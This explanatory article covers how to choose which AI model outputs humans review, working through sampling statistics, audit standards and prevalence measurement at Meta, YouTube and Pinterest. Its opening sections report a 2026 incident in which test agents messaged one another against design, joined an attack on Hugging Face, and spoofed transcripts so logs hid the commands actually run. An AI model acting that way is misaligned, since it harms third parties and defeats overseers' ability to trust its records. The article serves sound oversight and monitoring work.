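# How to choose which AI model outputs people review

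## Why most model outputs go unread, and what a human audit is for

In human review, people read what an AI system has produced and judge whether it is acceptable. An output can be a single chatbot reply, a whole conversation, or an agent transcript, which is the log of a model working through a long task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Widely used AI systems produce far more outputs than people can read, so every review program chooses, deliberately or not, which ones to review.

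A 2026 investigation shows how far model outputs can exceed what people have time to read. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to message one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts to get through, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read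 a million tokens, so a single reader would have needed more than thirty working years even if every transcript had been only a million tokens long.

The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents searched the transcripts and selected a small number of snippets for people to inspect, using roughly $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI supplied free. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which nobody could check in full. METR thought a careful human with enough time would have made fewer errors than its agents did, but that the work would have been infeasible in the time available without them.

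Ordinary use presents the same problem on a larger scale. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University digest *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A year later, OpenAI put its active users above a billion, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Agents also generate intermediate steps and results faster than their users can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

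OpenAI uses an automatic monitor to flag its internal coding agents' activity for human review. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that the monitor had covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months. No real conversations set off its most severe alert. About 1,000 set off a moderate alert and went to human teams, and many of those came from deliberate internal tests. These figures imply that the alerts sent people roughly one record in tens of thousands.

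### Finding, estimating and labeling

People read outputs to find individual failures so that someone can act on them, to estimate how common failures are, and to produce labels that improve a detector. A label is a person's verdict on one output, and a detector is any model or program that scores outputs for signs of failure. Even a well-chosen batch of outputs usually will not serve all three purposes.

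METR's investigation includes clear examples of both finding and estimating. Some of the agents had learned to "spoof" their transcripts, so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. METR ran a classifier over every transcript and found 96 with clear evidence of spoofing, about 7% of the total. That count was a poor measure of how common spoofing was, because METR also came across several cases the classifier had missed, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR therefore expected the true share to be somewhat higher.

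To estimate how much of the agents' activity its transcripts covered, METR also drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A random sample this small would have been a very poor way to look for spoofing, but METR needed messages from outside its dataset because searching the transcripts it already had could not have shown how many were missing.

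A large literature on active learning studies which items people should label so that a model improves with fewer labels. One of the simplest techniques is uncertainty sampling, which selects the item whose predicted probability of belonging to the class is closest to one half, where the model is least sure. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) argued in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* that typical active-learning strategies suit neither finding members of a class nor estimating how common the class is, and they gave each goal its own objective. This matters for audits, where it is natural to borrow active-learning methods because the tools exist and the problem looks similar.

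For finding, which they call active search, the value of a set of reviews is the number of targets in it:

u = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ

where yᵢ is 1 if the i-th item reviewed is a target and 0 if not. For estimating, which they call active surveying, the value is minus the variance of the total number of targets, given the labels so far. The best set of reviews is then the one that leaves the least doubt about the total. Neither formula gives any credit for an accurate model. A reviewer could do very well at either task and still end up with a model that is wrong across large parts of the data.

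Which output to review depends on the goal. Suppose a detector gives one output a 90% chance of being a failure, another a 50% chance, and each of 9.99 million others a 1 in 20,000 chance. With only one review left, someone searching for failures reads the 90% output because it is the most likely to be one. Uncertainty sampling picks the 50% output. By the detector's estimates, the other 9.99 million outputs contain about 500 failures, but if those estimates are off by a factor of two, the true number differs by hundreds. Anyone who wants to estimate the total number of failures therefore has to review outputs from this group, even though each one is almost certainly fine.

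Even when the only goal is to find bad outputs, reading the most suspicious one first is not always best. Garnett and colleagues give an example with three items and two reviews. Two of the items are linked, with a 30% chance that both are targets and a 70% chance that neither is. The third is independent and has a 40% chance of being a target. A searcher who always checks the likeliest item first starts with the third, then tries one of the pair, and finds 0.7 targets on average. It is better to start with one of the pair. If it is a target, the searcher checks the other, which must be one too, and if not, the searcher checks the third item. This finds 2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88 targets on average. The same reasoning applies wherever failures share a cause, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, where the spoofing technique spread from agent to agent over the message board.

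Recent experiments on language models support the distinction between finding failures and estimating accuracy. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) repeated earlier work on choosing test cases with language models that analyze computer code, using budgets from 50 to 800 cases. Statistical sampling that spread its picks over diverse cases gave the most reliable estimates of accuracy, while strategies aimed at failures found them sooner. This held across budgets. The failures were wrong answers on test sets, which are presumably far more common than grave harm, so the result doesn't settle which method to use for rare events.

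*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) makes the same distinction for repeated testing, between measuring how often failures occur across all replies and finding which apparently clean prompts could still produce one. Because a model's replies vary, it may answer a prompt acceptably the first few times and fail on a later try. The paper used information from the prompts to choose which apparently clean ones to test further, and this found more hidden failures within a limited budget on AIR-Bench, a set of safety test prompts.

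A tool can also work well for one purpose but not another. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI models as auditors of agent transcripts and judged them extremely useful for assessing how common bad behavior is, but not feasible when people need to catch nearly every case. This is because people can check a sample of an auditor's verdicts and correct the total for its errors, but the correction doesn't show which transcripts it got wrong.

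### The basic measures

Five quantities are enough to compare most ways of choosing outputs. Take a batch of 1,000 outputs of which 10 are failures.

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are failures, here 1%. The review budget is the number of outputs people can read in a given period, here 50. Staffing presumably determines this number more often than statistical calculation does. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that no method for calculating how many items need human review is widely adopted.

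Now suppose a method selects 50 outputs and 5 of them are failures. Its precision, the share of the selected outputs that are failures, is 5 in 50, or 10%. Its recall, the share of all failures that it finds, is 5 in 10, or 50%. Its lift is the failure rate among the selected outputs divided by the base rate, which is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. A method with a lift of 1 does no better than chance.

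*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) shows how to measure lift. An AI agent searched a large collection of Slovak web pages for groups of defective documents. A native speaker then judged 358 documents without knowing where each had come from. The sample included 25 documents from each of the agent's seven findings, 11 or 12 from each of twelve groups proposed by simpler baseline methods, and 40 controls drawn uniformly from the collection. A group's lift is its defect rate, or precision, divided by the defect rate among the controls, which estimates the base rate. The design works when defects are fairly common. If only one document in 10,000 were bad, 40 controls would almost never include one, leaving no usable base rate to divide by.

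### Ten million outputs and two thousand reviews

Serious failures are rare in this way. A serious failure is an output that, in a careful human reviewer's judgment, did or could do grave harm. Suppose a company's AI system produces 10 million outputs a month, about as many messages as ChatGPT users sent every six minutes in mid-2025. Of these, 1,000 are serious failures, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The company can afford 2,000 human reviews a month, which at five minutes each is about one full-time job. These numbers are invented, and real rates will depend on the product and on what counts as grave, but they let us compare very different methods on the same terms.

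If the company picks its 2,000 outputs uniformly at random, it finds 2,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.2 serious failures a month on average, or one every five months. The other 999 or so each month go unread. More generally, the expected number of finds is the budget times the base rate times the lift, so any improvement in lift carries straight through:

| Lift | Serious failures found per month | Precision | Recall |
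|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform choice) | 0.2 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 20 | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10% | 20% |
| 5,000 (every failure found) | 1,000 | 50% | 100% |

Precision stops at 50% in the bottom row because there are only 1,000 failures to fill 2,000 places.

A lift of 2 is realistic for a weak signal. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that conversations in which the user's sentiment deteriorates are roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Those conversations are useful for studying what annoys people and why. But if the same ratio held for serious failures, a reviewer who read only those conversations would find two failures every five months instead of one. Finding even a fifth of the failures would require a lift of 1,000, and 800 would still go unread each month.

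When a review method has high lift, the failure rate in the batch it selects overstates the rate in all outputs. If a method with a lift of 100 finds its 20 failures and someone at the company applies the batch's 1% failure rate to all outputs, they will estimate 100,000 serious failures a month, a hundred times too many. The uniform sample doesn't have this bias, but in most months it contains no failures. These figures also assume that reviewers recognize every serious failure they read, which is generous. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI systems wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires.

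### Ways of choosing

A simple random sample gives every output the same chance of human review. Stratified and weighted samples are also random, but they set different, known chances for different outputs so that people read more of the kinds that seem risky. In sampling by disagreement, several judges, human or AI, score the same output, and people review the outputs whose scores conflict. Sampling by reward margin uses a reward model, which has learned from human preferences to score responses, and selects prompts by the gap between the scores of two responses. Sampling for unusual outputs selects those that differ most from the rest, in whatever way. Automatic reviewers are AI models or classifiers that read the outputs first and score or flag some of them for people.

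## Random samples

To draw a simple random sample, the company in the running example would number its 10 million outputs and have a computer pick 2,000 of the numbers at random. Every output then has the same inclusion probability, 1 in 5,000, whatever it contains. On average, any group of outputs appears in the sample in proportion to its size, even if nobody had that group in mind when the company drew the sample.

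Suppose an update causes the model to invent quotations and attribute them to real people in 50,000 of the month's outputs. Nobody expected this, so no keyword list or detector covers it. The random sample will contain about ten of these outputs on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000. Reviewers can therefore find the problem without having predicted it, though they still have to notice that the quotations are false.

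Simple random sampling always gives unbiased estimates, meaning they are neither too high nor too low on average. But the margin of error can be large, as Barnett (2021) points out in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*. This is the main difficulty when failures are rare.

### The chance of finding a failure

Let p be the base rate and n the number of reviews. One randomly chosen output has a 1 − p chance of being acceptable, and n of them have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of all being acceptable. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

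1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This doesn't account for how each pick slightly changes what is left to pick from, but the omission makes almost no difference when the sample is a small share of the whole.

With p = 1/10,000 and n = 2,000, the company's chance of finding at least one serious failure in a month is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or 18%. It will find none in about four months out of five. For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p reviews. That is 30,000 reviews, or fifteen months of reviewing at 2,000 a month.

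If the company picks individual outputs at random, the formula holds even when failures come in clusters. It doesn't hold if the company picks users at random and reads everything they received. Suppose a million users receive ten outputs each, and all 1,000 failures went to the same 100 users. Reading every output for 200 random users also takes 2,000 reviews and finds 0.2 failures a month on average. But the chance of finding any is only 2%, because the company will usually miss all 100 users and occasionally find ten failures at once.

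### What a clean sample rules out

Most months the company will have a clean sample, one with no failures in it, and will want to know what it can conclude. The same formula gives the answer. If the true rate were p, a clean sample would have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n reviews with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher than that, a clean sample would have happened less than 5% of the time.

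For 2,000 reviews the bound is 0.15%, or 15,000 serious failures a month. The true number is 1,000, so a clean month is consistent with a problem fifteen times as large as the real one. Pooling several months helps, if the failure rate stays steady:

| Random reviews | Time needed | Chance of at least one find | Upper bound if clean | Failures a month at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 month | 18% | 0.15% | 15,000 |
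| 6,000 | 3 months | 45% | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| 24,000 | 1 year | 91% | 0.0125% | 1,250 |
| 30,000 | 15 months | 95% | 0.01% | 1,000 |

Few AI products stay the same for a year, so the lower rows describe an average over several versions of the model, and a bad version could go unnoticed in that average.

When the sample contains failures, the usual confidence interval for the failure rate is the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The lower end of a 95% interval is the failure rate at which a sample of the same size would contain at least this many failures only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which it would contain this many or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

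If the company finds one serious failure in its 2,000 reviews, the obvious estimate is 1 in 2,000, or 5,000 failures a month, which is five times the true number. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.0013% to 0.28%, or roughly 130 to 28,000 failures a month. The textbook shortcut, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.05% to 0.15%, a range that includes impossible negative rates and has a much too low upper limit.

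Finding one failure therefore reveals very little about the failure rate, but it proves that this kind of failure happens and gives the company an example to investigate.

### Why the percentage reviewed matters little

These formulas depend on n, the number of outputs reviewed, and not on the total number of outputs, although people often describe a review program by the percentage it covers. A smaller company with the same base rate might have only 100,000 outputs a month, 10 of them serious failures. If both companies review 2,000 outputs, the smaller one covers 2% of its total and the larger one 0.02%, but their chances of finding at least one serious failure are nearly the same, at 18.3% and 18.1%.

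Reviewing a fixed percentage of outputs can therefore protect some products much better than others. If a product has 5,000 outputs a month and a 1% review quota, people read 50 of them, and if they find no failures, the failure rate could still be about 6%. With 10 million outputs, the same quota means 100,000 reviews, and finding no failures rules out a failure rate above 0.003%.

The percentage of outputs that people read starts to matter when it is large. If they read 2,000 of 4,000 outputs, each failure has a 50% chance of being in the sample. The sample would miss all of five failures only about 3% of the time, so if it contains none, the company can rule out more than four failures in the full set. That limits the failure rate to 0.1%, compared with 0.15% if the 2,000 outputs came from a much larger set.

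### How auditors use the same arithmetic

Financial auditors use discovery sampling to look for fraud and other serious irregularities. They choose the lowest rate that would matter, then take a sample large enough to have, say, a 95% chance of including at least one case if cases occur at that rate. Finding one case is enough to stop sampling and start an investigation. The 30,000 reviews calculated above are a discovery sample for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

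Acceptance sampling comes from factory inspection. An inspector tests n items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than c are defective. The inspector can make two mistakes, accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one, and allowing no defects mainly guards against the first. Suppose the company reads 30,000 outputs from each month and accepts the month only if it finds no serious failures. It will reject 95% of months in which 1 in 10,000 outputs is a serious failure, but also 26% of months in which the rate is ten times lower. If it reads about 47,400 outputs and allows one serious failure, it will still reject 95% of months with the higher rate, but only 8% of months with the lower rate.

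The audit standards treat these two mistakes differently. *AS 2315* is the main American standard, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Under this standard, wrongly rejecting sound accounts makes an audit less efficient, since further work would ordinarily correct the mistake, while wrongly accepting unsound accounts makes it less effective at detecting misstatements. An AI company likewise loses some time when it investigates a false alarm, but it may leave a dangerous model in use if it trusts a clean sample too much.

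Before sampling, auditors decide how much error they could accept. The PCAOB calls this tolerable misstatement for amounts of money, and the tolerable rate of deviation for checks on whether staff followed a procedure. It suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or possibly less where the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more where the auditor relies on it less. By the formula above, 59 items with no deviations are enough to rule out a rate of 5% with 95% confidence, and 29 are enough for 10%. Audit samples can be this small because the tolerable rates are high. A tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000 is 500 times lower than 5% and takes about 500 times as many reviews.

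The international auditing standard, ISA 530, sets no fixed sample size. The version published by the UK's Financial Reporting Council requires auditors to take a sample large enough to reduce sampling risk to an acceptably low level, and to give every item a chance of selection. Sampling risk is the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than checking everything would. The standard allows nonstatistical samples, but the Irish version, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), reserves the word "statistical" for samples that auditors select at random and evaluate with probability theory. The PCAOB also permits both kinds, and expects a nonstatistical sample to be at least about as large as a well-designed statistical one.

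Several of the PCAOB's other rules carry over to model outputs:

- Auditors must project the errors they find onto the whole population. If 50 items out of 1,000 contain $3,000 of overstatements, the projected overstatement is $60,000. They then compare the projection with the tolerable amount and allow for sampling risk.
- They must sample from a list that could contain the error. Nobody can find missing purchases by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, a sample of logged transcripts can't reveal agents that ran without a log, which is why METR started from the message board when it checked its coverage.
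- If they can't examine an item, they ask whether counting it as an error would change the conclusion. If 20 of the company's 2,000 sampled transcripts were unreadable, counting them as failures would turn a clean sample into a 1% failure rate, so the company would need another way to check them.
- They examine individually any item for which they can't accept sampling risk, such as one large enough to exceed the tolerable amount by itself. An AI company might treat an agent's changes to a hospital's records this way.

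The PCAOB also warns of nonsampling risk, which includes the chance that an auditor looks at an error and doesn't recognize it. A larger sample doesn't reduce this risk.

### How Meta and YouTube measure prevalence

The largest published examples of this kind of estimation come from social media. Meta defines prevalence as the share of content views that went to content breaking its rules. To calculate it, the company samples the content people saw and labels what broke the rules (Facebook, 2019). It compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe.

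Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) found that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook and 0.14% to 0.15% on Instagram. Both shares of violent and graphic content had risen by about 0.05 percentage points since the end of 2025, which Meta attributed to real-world events.

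YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the percentage of views that went to videos breaking its Community Guidelines. YouTube samples views, trained reviewers judge the videos, and the company publishes the estimate with a 95% confidence interval. Google's *Transparency Report* gives a rate of 0.08% to 0.09% for the last quarter of 2024, down from 0.63% to 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, the metric leaves out spam and livestreams but includes livestreams watched later as ordinary videos.

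Both companies count views because a video that millions of people watch can do more harm than one that few people see. The choice matters less for a chatbot, where usually one person reads each reply. Counting views could be misleading for agents, since an agent can do damage even if nobody reads the transcript.

These estimates require people to review large samples. Barnett, whose review Google commissioned and paid for, based his calculations on a sample of 4,000 views a day, or roughly 360,000 a quarter. In early 2021 this gave an estimate of 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. A simple random sample would have needed about 690,000 views for the same margin. YouTube needed fewer because it stratifies its sample by a classifier's risk scores.

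At YouTube's pace, the company in the running example would read 120,000 outputs a month, sixty times its budget. A uniform sample of that size would contain about 12 serious failures, and the exact interval for the monthly total would be about 520 to 1,750. With that precision, the company could notice if the number of failures tripled, but probably not if it rose by a quarter.

A measured rate can also change when users' experience hasn't. On Instagram, the prevalence of adult nudity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed this to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how people labeled the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had reported a similar effect for violent content on Facebook. YouTube's rate rose slightly after YouTube tightened its gambling rules in early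 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The confidence intervals don't account for any of these changes, and Google states that YouTube's intervals don't account for the quality of reviewers' decisions. To tell a change in the model from a change in labeling, anyone tracking a failure rate over time therefore needs to have current reviewers relabel some old outputs under the current rules.

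### The cost of reading ordinary outputs

Reviewers who read a random sample spend nearly all their time on outputs that are fine. In the running example, finding each serious failure takes 833 hours of reading, compared with about eight hours when outputs are selected with a lift of 100. Random review is therefore inefficient if the only goal is to find serious failures.

Without a random sample, the company can't tell how well its other methods work. Suppose a detector leads reviewers to 300 serious failures in a month. Its recall could be 90% or 3%, depending on how many failures it missed, and reviewers can't work that out from the outputs it flagged. Facebook had a similar problem with its proactive rate, the share of the hate speech it removed that it had found before any user reported it. A platform could have a proactive rate of 100% and still miss most of its hate speech, as long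 as users didn't report it either. Facebook's rate had passed 97% by 2021, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it "doesn’t tell us what we are missing" and treated prevalence as the more important metric.

This reply is right in principle, but for serious failures the check is very weak at ordinary budgets. Suppose the company spends a month's budget on random checks of unflagged outputs. The sample would contain no failures 98% of the time if the detector had caught 900 of the 1,000 failures, and 87% of the time if it had caught only 300. After a month of checking, the company could hardly tell an excellent detector from a poor one, though it would probably notice one that was missing tens of thousands of failures.

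Random review is much better at measuring common problems than rare ones. If 1% of outputs contain a milder fault, a random sample of 2,000 will include about 20 cases, enough to estimate the rate at between 0.6% and 1.5%. Random review can also reveal problems nobody expected. These are good reasons to spend part of a review budget on it, but not all of it. Weighted samples can measure such rates too. The system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) is more likely to select risky and widely seen content, and still produces unbiased estimates.

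## Stratified and weighted samples

Before anyone reads an output, the company usually knows something about it, such as which product it came from, whether the model could make payments, or what score a detector gave it. Stratified and weighted samples use this information to set each output's chance of review, while a simple random sample gives every output the same chance. The company can correct for unequal chances when it estimates the failure rate.

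### Dividing reviews among strata

To draw a stratified sample, the company sorts its outputs into non-overlapping groups, or strata, and takes a simple random sample from each. To estimate the overall failure rate, it multiplies the failure rate it finds in each stratum by that stratum's share of all outputs, and adds up the results. If 1% of outputs are in a stratum with a 2% failure rate and the other 99% are in one with a 0.1% rate, the overall rate is 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%.

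This estimate is unbiased even if the strata are badly chosen. When a detector sorts the outputs by risk, people still decide which sampled outputs are failures. An inaccurate or unfair detector can therefore make the estimate less precise but can't bias it, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out.

The company also has to decide how many reviews each stratum gets. Under proportional allocation, a stratum with 1% of the outputs gets 1% of the reviews. This removes one kind of bad luck, since a simple random sample may happen to include too many or too few risky outputs. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of reviews. It assigns reviews in proportion to each stratum's size times its standard deviation:

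nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / (N₁S₁ + N₂S₂ + …)

Here n is the total number of reviews, Nₕ is the number of outputs in stratum h, and Sₕ is the standard deviation of the verdicts in that stratum. If a share p of the outputs in a stratum are failures, Sₕ is √(p(1 − p)). It is largest when half the outputs are failures and close to zero when nearly all are fine, so a few reviews are enough to estimate the failure rate of a stratum where failures are rare.

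Suppose the 1% of outputs with the highest detector scores in the running example contain 600 of the 1,000 serious failures. These 100,000 high-risk outputs have a failure rate of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 0.077. The other 9.9 million outputs contain 400 failures, so they have a failure rate of 0.004% and a standard deviation of 0.0064. Size times standard deviation is about 7,700 for the high-risk stratum and 62,900 for the low-risk one, so Neyman allocation gives the high-risk stratum 219 of the 2,000 reviews.

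| Division of the 2,000 reviews | High-risk outputs reviewed | Serious failures found per month | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | 0.2 | 0.022 |
| Proportional allocation | 20 | 0.2 | 0.022 |
| Neyman allocation | 219 | 1.4 | 0.016 |
| 60% to the high-risk stratum | 1,200 | 7.2 | 0.022 |
| Everything to the high-risk stratum | 2,000 | 12 | no overall estimate |

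The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. Neyman allocation reduces it from 0.022 to 0.016 percentage points, which is still larger than the true rate of 0.01%. In failures per month, the error falls from about 2,240 to 1,580, while the true number is 1,000. Reviewing only outputs from the high-risk stratum finds 12 failures a month, but gives no information about the 9.9 million outputs that contain the other 400.

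The allocation in the fourth row finds 36 times as many failures as a simple random sample, with the same standard error. But it includes only 800 reviews of low-risk outputs, and in 97% of months those reviews will find no failures. By the rule of three, if all 800 outputs pass, there could still be up to about 37,000 failures in the low-risk stratum. If a simple random sample of 2,000 finds no failures, the limit is about 15,000 across both strata. Even Neyman allocation, with 1,781 low-risk reviews, has a limit of about 16,600 in the low-risk stratum. Each review the company moves to the high-risk stratum makes it less able to notice a large problem that its detector misses.

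The estimates also vary widely from month to month. Under Neyman allocation, people find no low-risk failures in 93% of months, and the estimate in those months averages about 600. Each low-risk failure they do find adds about 5,600 to that month's estimate. The average over many months is correct, but a company that computes its standard error from one month's sample will usually think its estimate is much more precise than it is.

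YouTube's stratified estimates are much more precise, but its violation rate was eighteen times the base rate here and its samples are far larger.

### Weighting individual outputs

Every output in a stratum has the same chance of review. The company could instead use the detector's scores to give each output its own inclusion probability. The sample will then contain too many risky outputs, so the company has to reweight what it finds. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, divides each failure by its inclusion probability πᵢ:

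estimated number of failures = sum of 1/πᵢ over the failures found

A failure that had a 1 in 100 chance of review counts as 100 failures when it is reviewed, so it adds exactly one to the estimate on average. The same holds for any inclusion probability above zero. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, from 1943, is for sampling with replacement, where the same output can be drawn more than once. If each of n draws has probability pᵢ of picking a particular failure, that failure counts as 1/(npᵢ) each time it is drawn.

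When failures are rare, the estimate is most precise if each output's inclusion probability is proportional to the square root of its chance of being a failure. An output that is 100 times as likely to be a failure should be only ten times as likely to enter the sample. Neyman allocation follows the same rule. In the example, the high-risk outputs are about 150 times as likely to be failures as the low-risk ones, but only about 12 times as likely to be reviewed.

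Financial auditors use a version called monetary unit sampling, in which every dollar on the books has the same chance of selection. Suppose a company's customers owe it $10 million and the auditor wants a sample of 200. The auditor picks a random starting point, selects every 50,000th dollar from there, and checks the invoices that contain those dollars. Any invoice for $50,000 or more is certain to be in the sample, and a $2,000 invoice has a 4% chance. If a sampled $2,000 invoice should have been for $1,500, the projected error is $500 / 0.04 = $12,500. Auditors usually get the same figure by working out that 25% of the invoice was wrong and taking 25% of the $50,000 interval.

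If the auditor finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on overstatement is about three intervals, or $150,000. This is the rule of three applied to dollars. The method detects understatement poorly, because an invoice recorded at far too low a value is unlikely to be selected and a missing one can't be. An AI company could weight agent transcripts by how much money each agent could move, but it would then rarely review an agent whose recorded access was far too low.

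### One failure with a tiny inclusion probability

A detector that rates a serious failure as almost certainly harmless can make a weighted estimate far too high. Suppose the company gives outputs with that rating a one-in-a-million chance of review. If one of them is a serious failure and enters the sample, it counts as a million failures. The estimate could jump from about 1,000 failures a month to about a million, a tenth of everything the system produced. The company can't just leave that failure out, because its estimates would then be too low on average.

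A failure with a very small chance of review will almost never enter the sample, but the possibility still makes the estimate less precise. If outputs enter the sample independently, a failure with inclusion probability π adds (1 − π)/π to the variance of the estimated total. In a simple random sample of 2,000, each failure has a 1 in 5,000 chance of review and adds about 5,000. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance adds about a million, so five of them add about as much variance as all 1,000 failures do in the simple random sample.

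The usual protection against the detector's worst mistakes is a minimum inclusion probability. If the company assigns half its reviews uniformly and half by score, every output has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of review, so no failure can count as more than 10,000, though that is still ten times the true monthly total.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to measure the prevalence of content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes the whole system in detail.

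Each day's population is everything that users saw at least once, which can be tens of millions of items. The system gives each item a weight:

w = C × (s + ε)

C is the number of views, s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item's chance of being sampled above zero. An item with no score yet gets a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out.

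The system then draws the sample by weighted reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the data and holds only the current sample in memory. For each item, it generates a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes a key, −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest keys, up to the day's labeling budget. A large weight makes a small key more likely, so popular and risky items are sampled more often.

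At Pinterest, an AI model labels the sampled items using a written policy that specialists have reviewed. Before Pinterest starts using a new metric, it compares the model's labels with the majority verdicts of three human reviews. After that, people keep checking a random subsample, drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample. Pinterest found that labeling this way cost less than a tenth as much as human review and produced decisions of comparable quality.

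Finally, the system reweights the labels with a ratio of two Hansen–Hurwitz estimates:

prevalence = sum of (C × Y / p) ÷ sum of (C / p)

Y is 1 if an item breaks the rules and 0 otherwise, and p is the item's chance of selection on each draw. Because p is proportional to C × (s + ε), the views cancel out, and each item counts in proportion to 1/(s + ε). If ε is negligible, a violation with a risk score of 0.01 counts 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

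In three policy areas, Pinterest's samples contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a weekly average. It does not disclose the actual violation rates.

Pinterest also simulated a population in which 0.5% of items were violations. With 10,000 labels, including the risk score in the sampling weights narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score. At the fourth power, a few low-scoring items counted so heavily in the estimate that the sample's effective size was only about 1% of its nominal size. Making the risk scores less accurate left the estimates unbiased but widened the intervals by up to 63%.

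Reweighting corrects for how the system chose the items, but not for wrong labels. If the AI model recognizes a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable items, the measured prevalence is rθ + f(1 − θ), where θ is the true prevalence. If the true prevalence and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, about half the measured violations are false. In the running example, the same false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 false failures a month alongside 1,000 real ones, so the problem would look about eleven times as large as it is.

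A standard correction, due to Rogan and Gladen, subtracts the false positives:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Pinterest applies this when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. But someone has to estimate f first, and 2,000 random human checks would leave a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points, or 7,000 failures a month, three times the error from using those 2,000 human labels as a random sample. People could instead check every output the AI labeled a failure, which would remove the false positives but not reveal the failures it missed.

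### Correcting automatic scores with human labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many automatic scores with a few human labels. A detector scores every output, people review a random sample, and the estimate is

average score over all outputs + average of (human label − score) over the reviewed outputs

Suppose a detector flags exactly 10% of the company's outputs for a mild fault. In a random sample of 2,000, it flags 205 and people find 190 faults. The detector overcounted by 15 in 2,000, or 0.75 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9.25% of all outputs.

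The precision of this estimate depends mainly on how often the detector and the reviewers disagree. If the fault occurs in 10% of outputs and they disagree on 4%, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, the standard error is 0.45 percentage points. Human labels alone would give 0.67, and matching the corrected estimate would take 4,500 of them. The correction is necessary because in every application that *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested, the confidence interval based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

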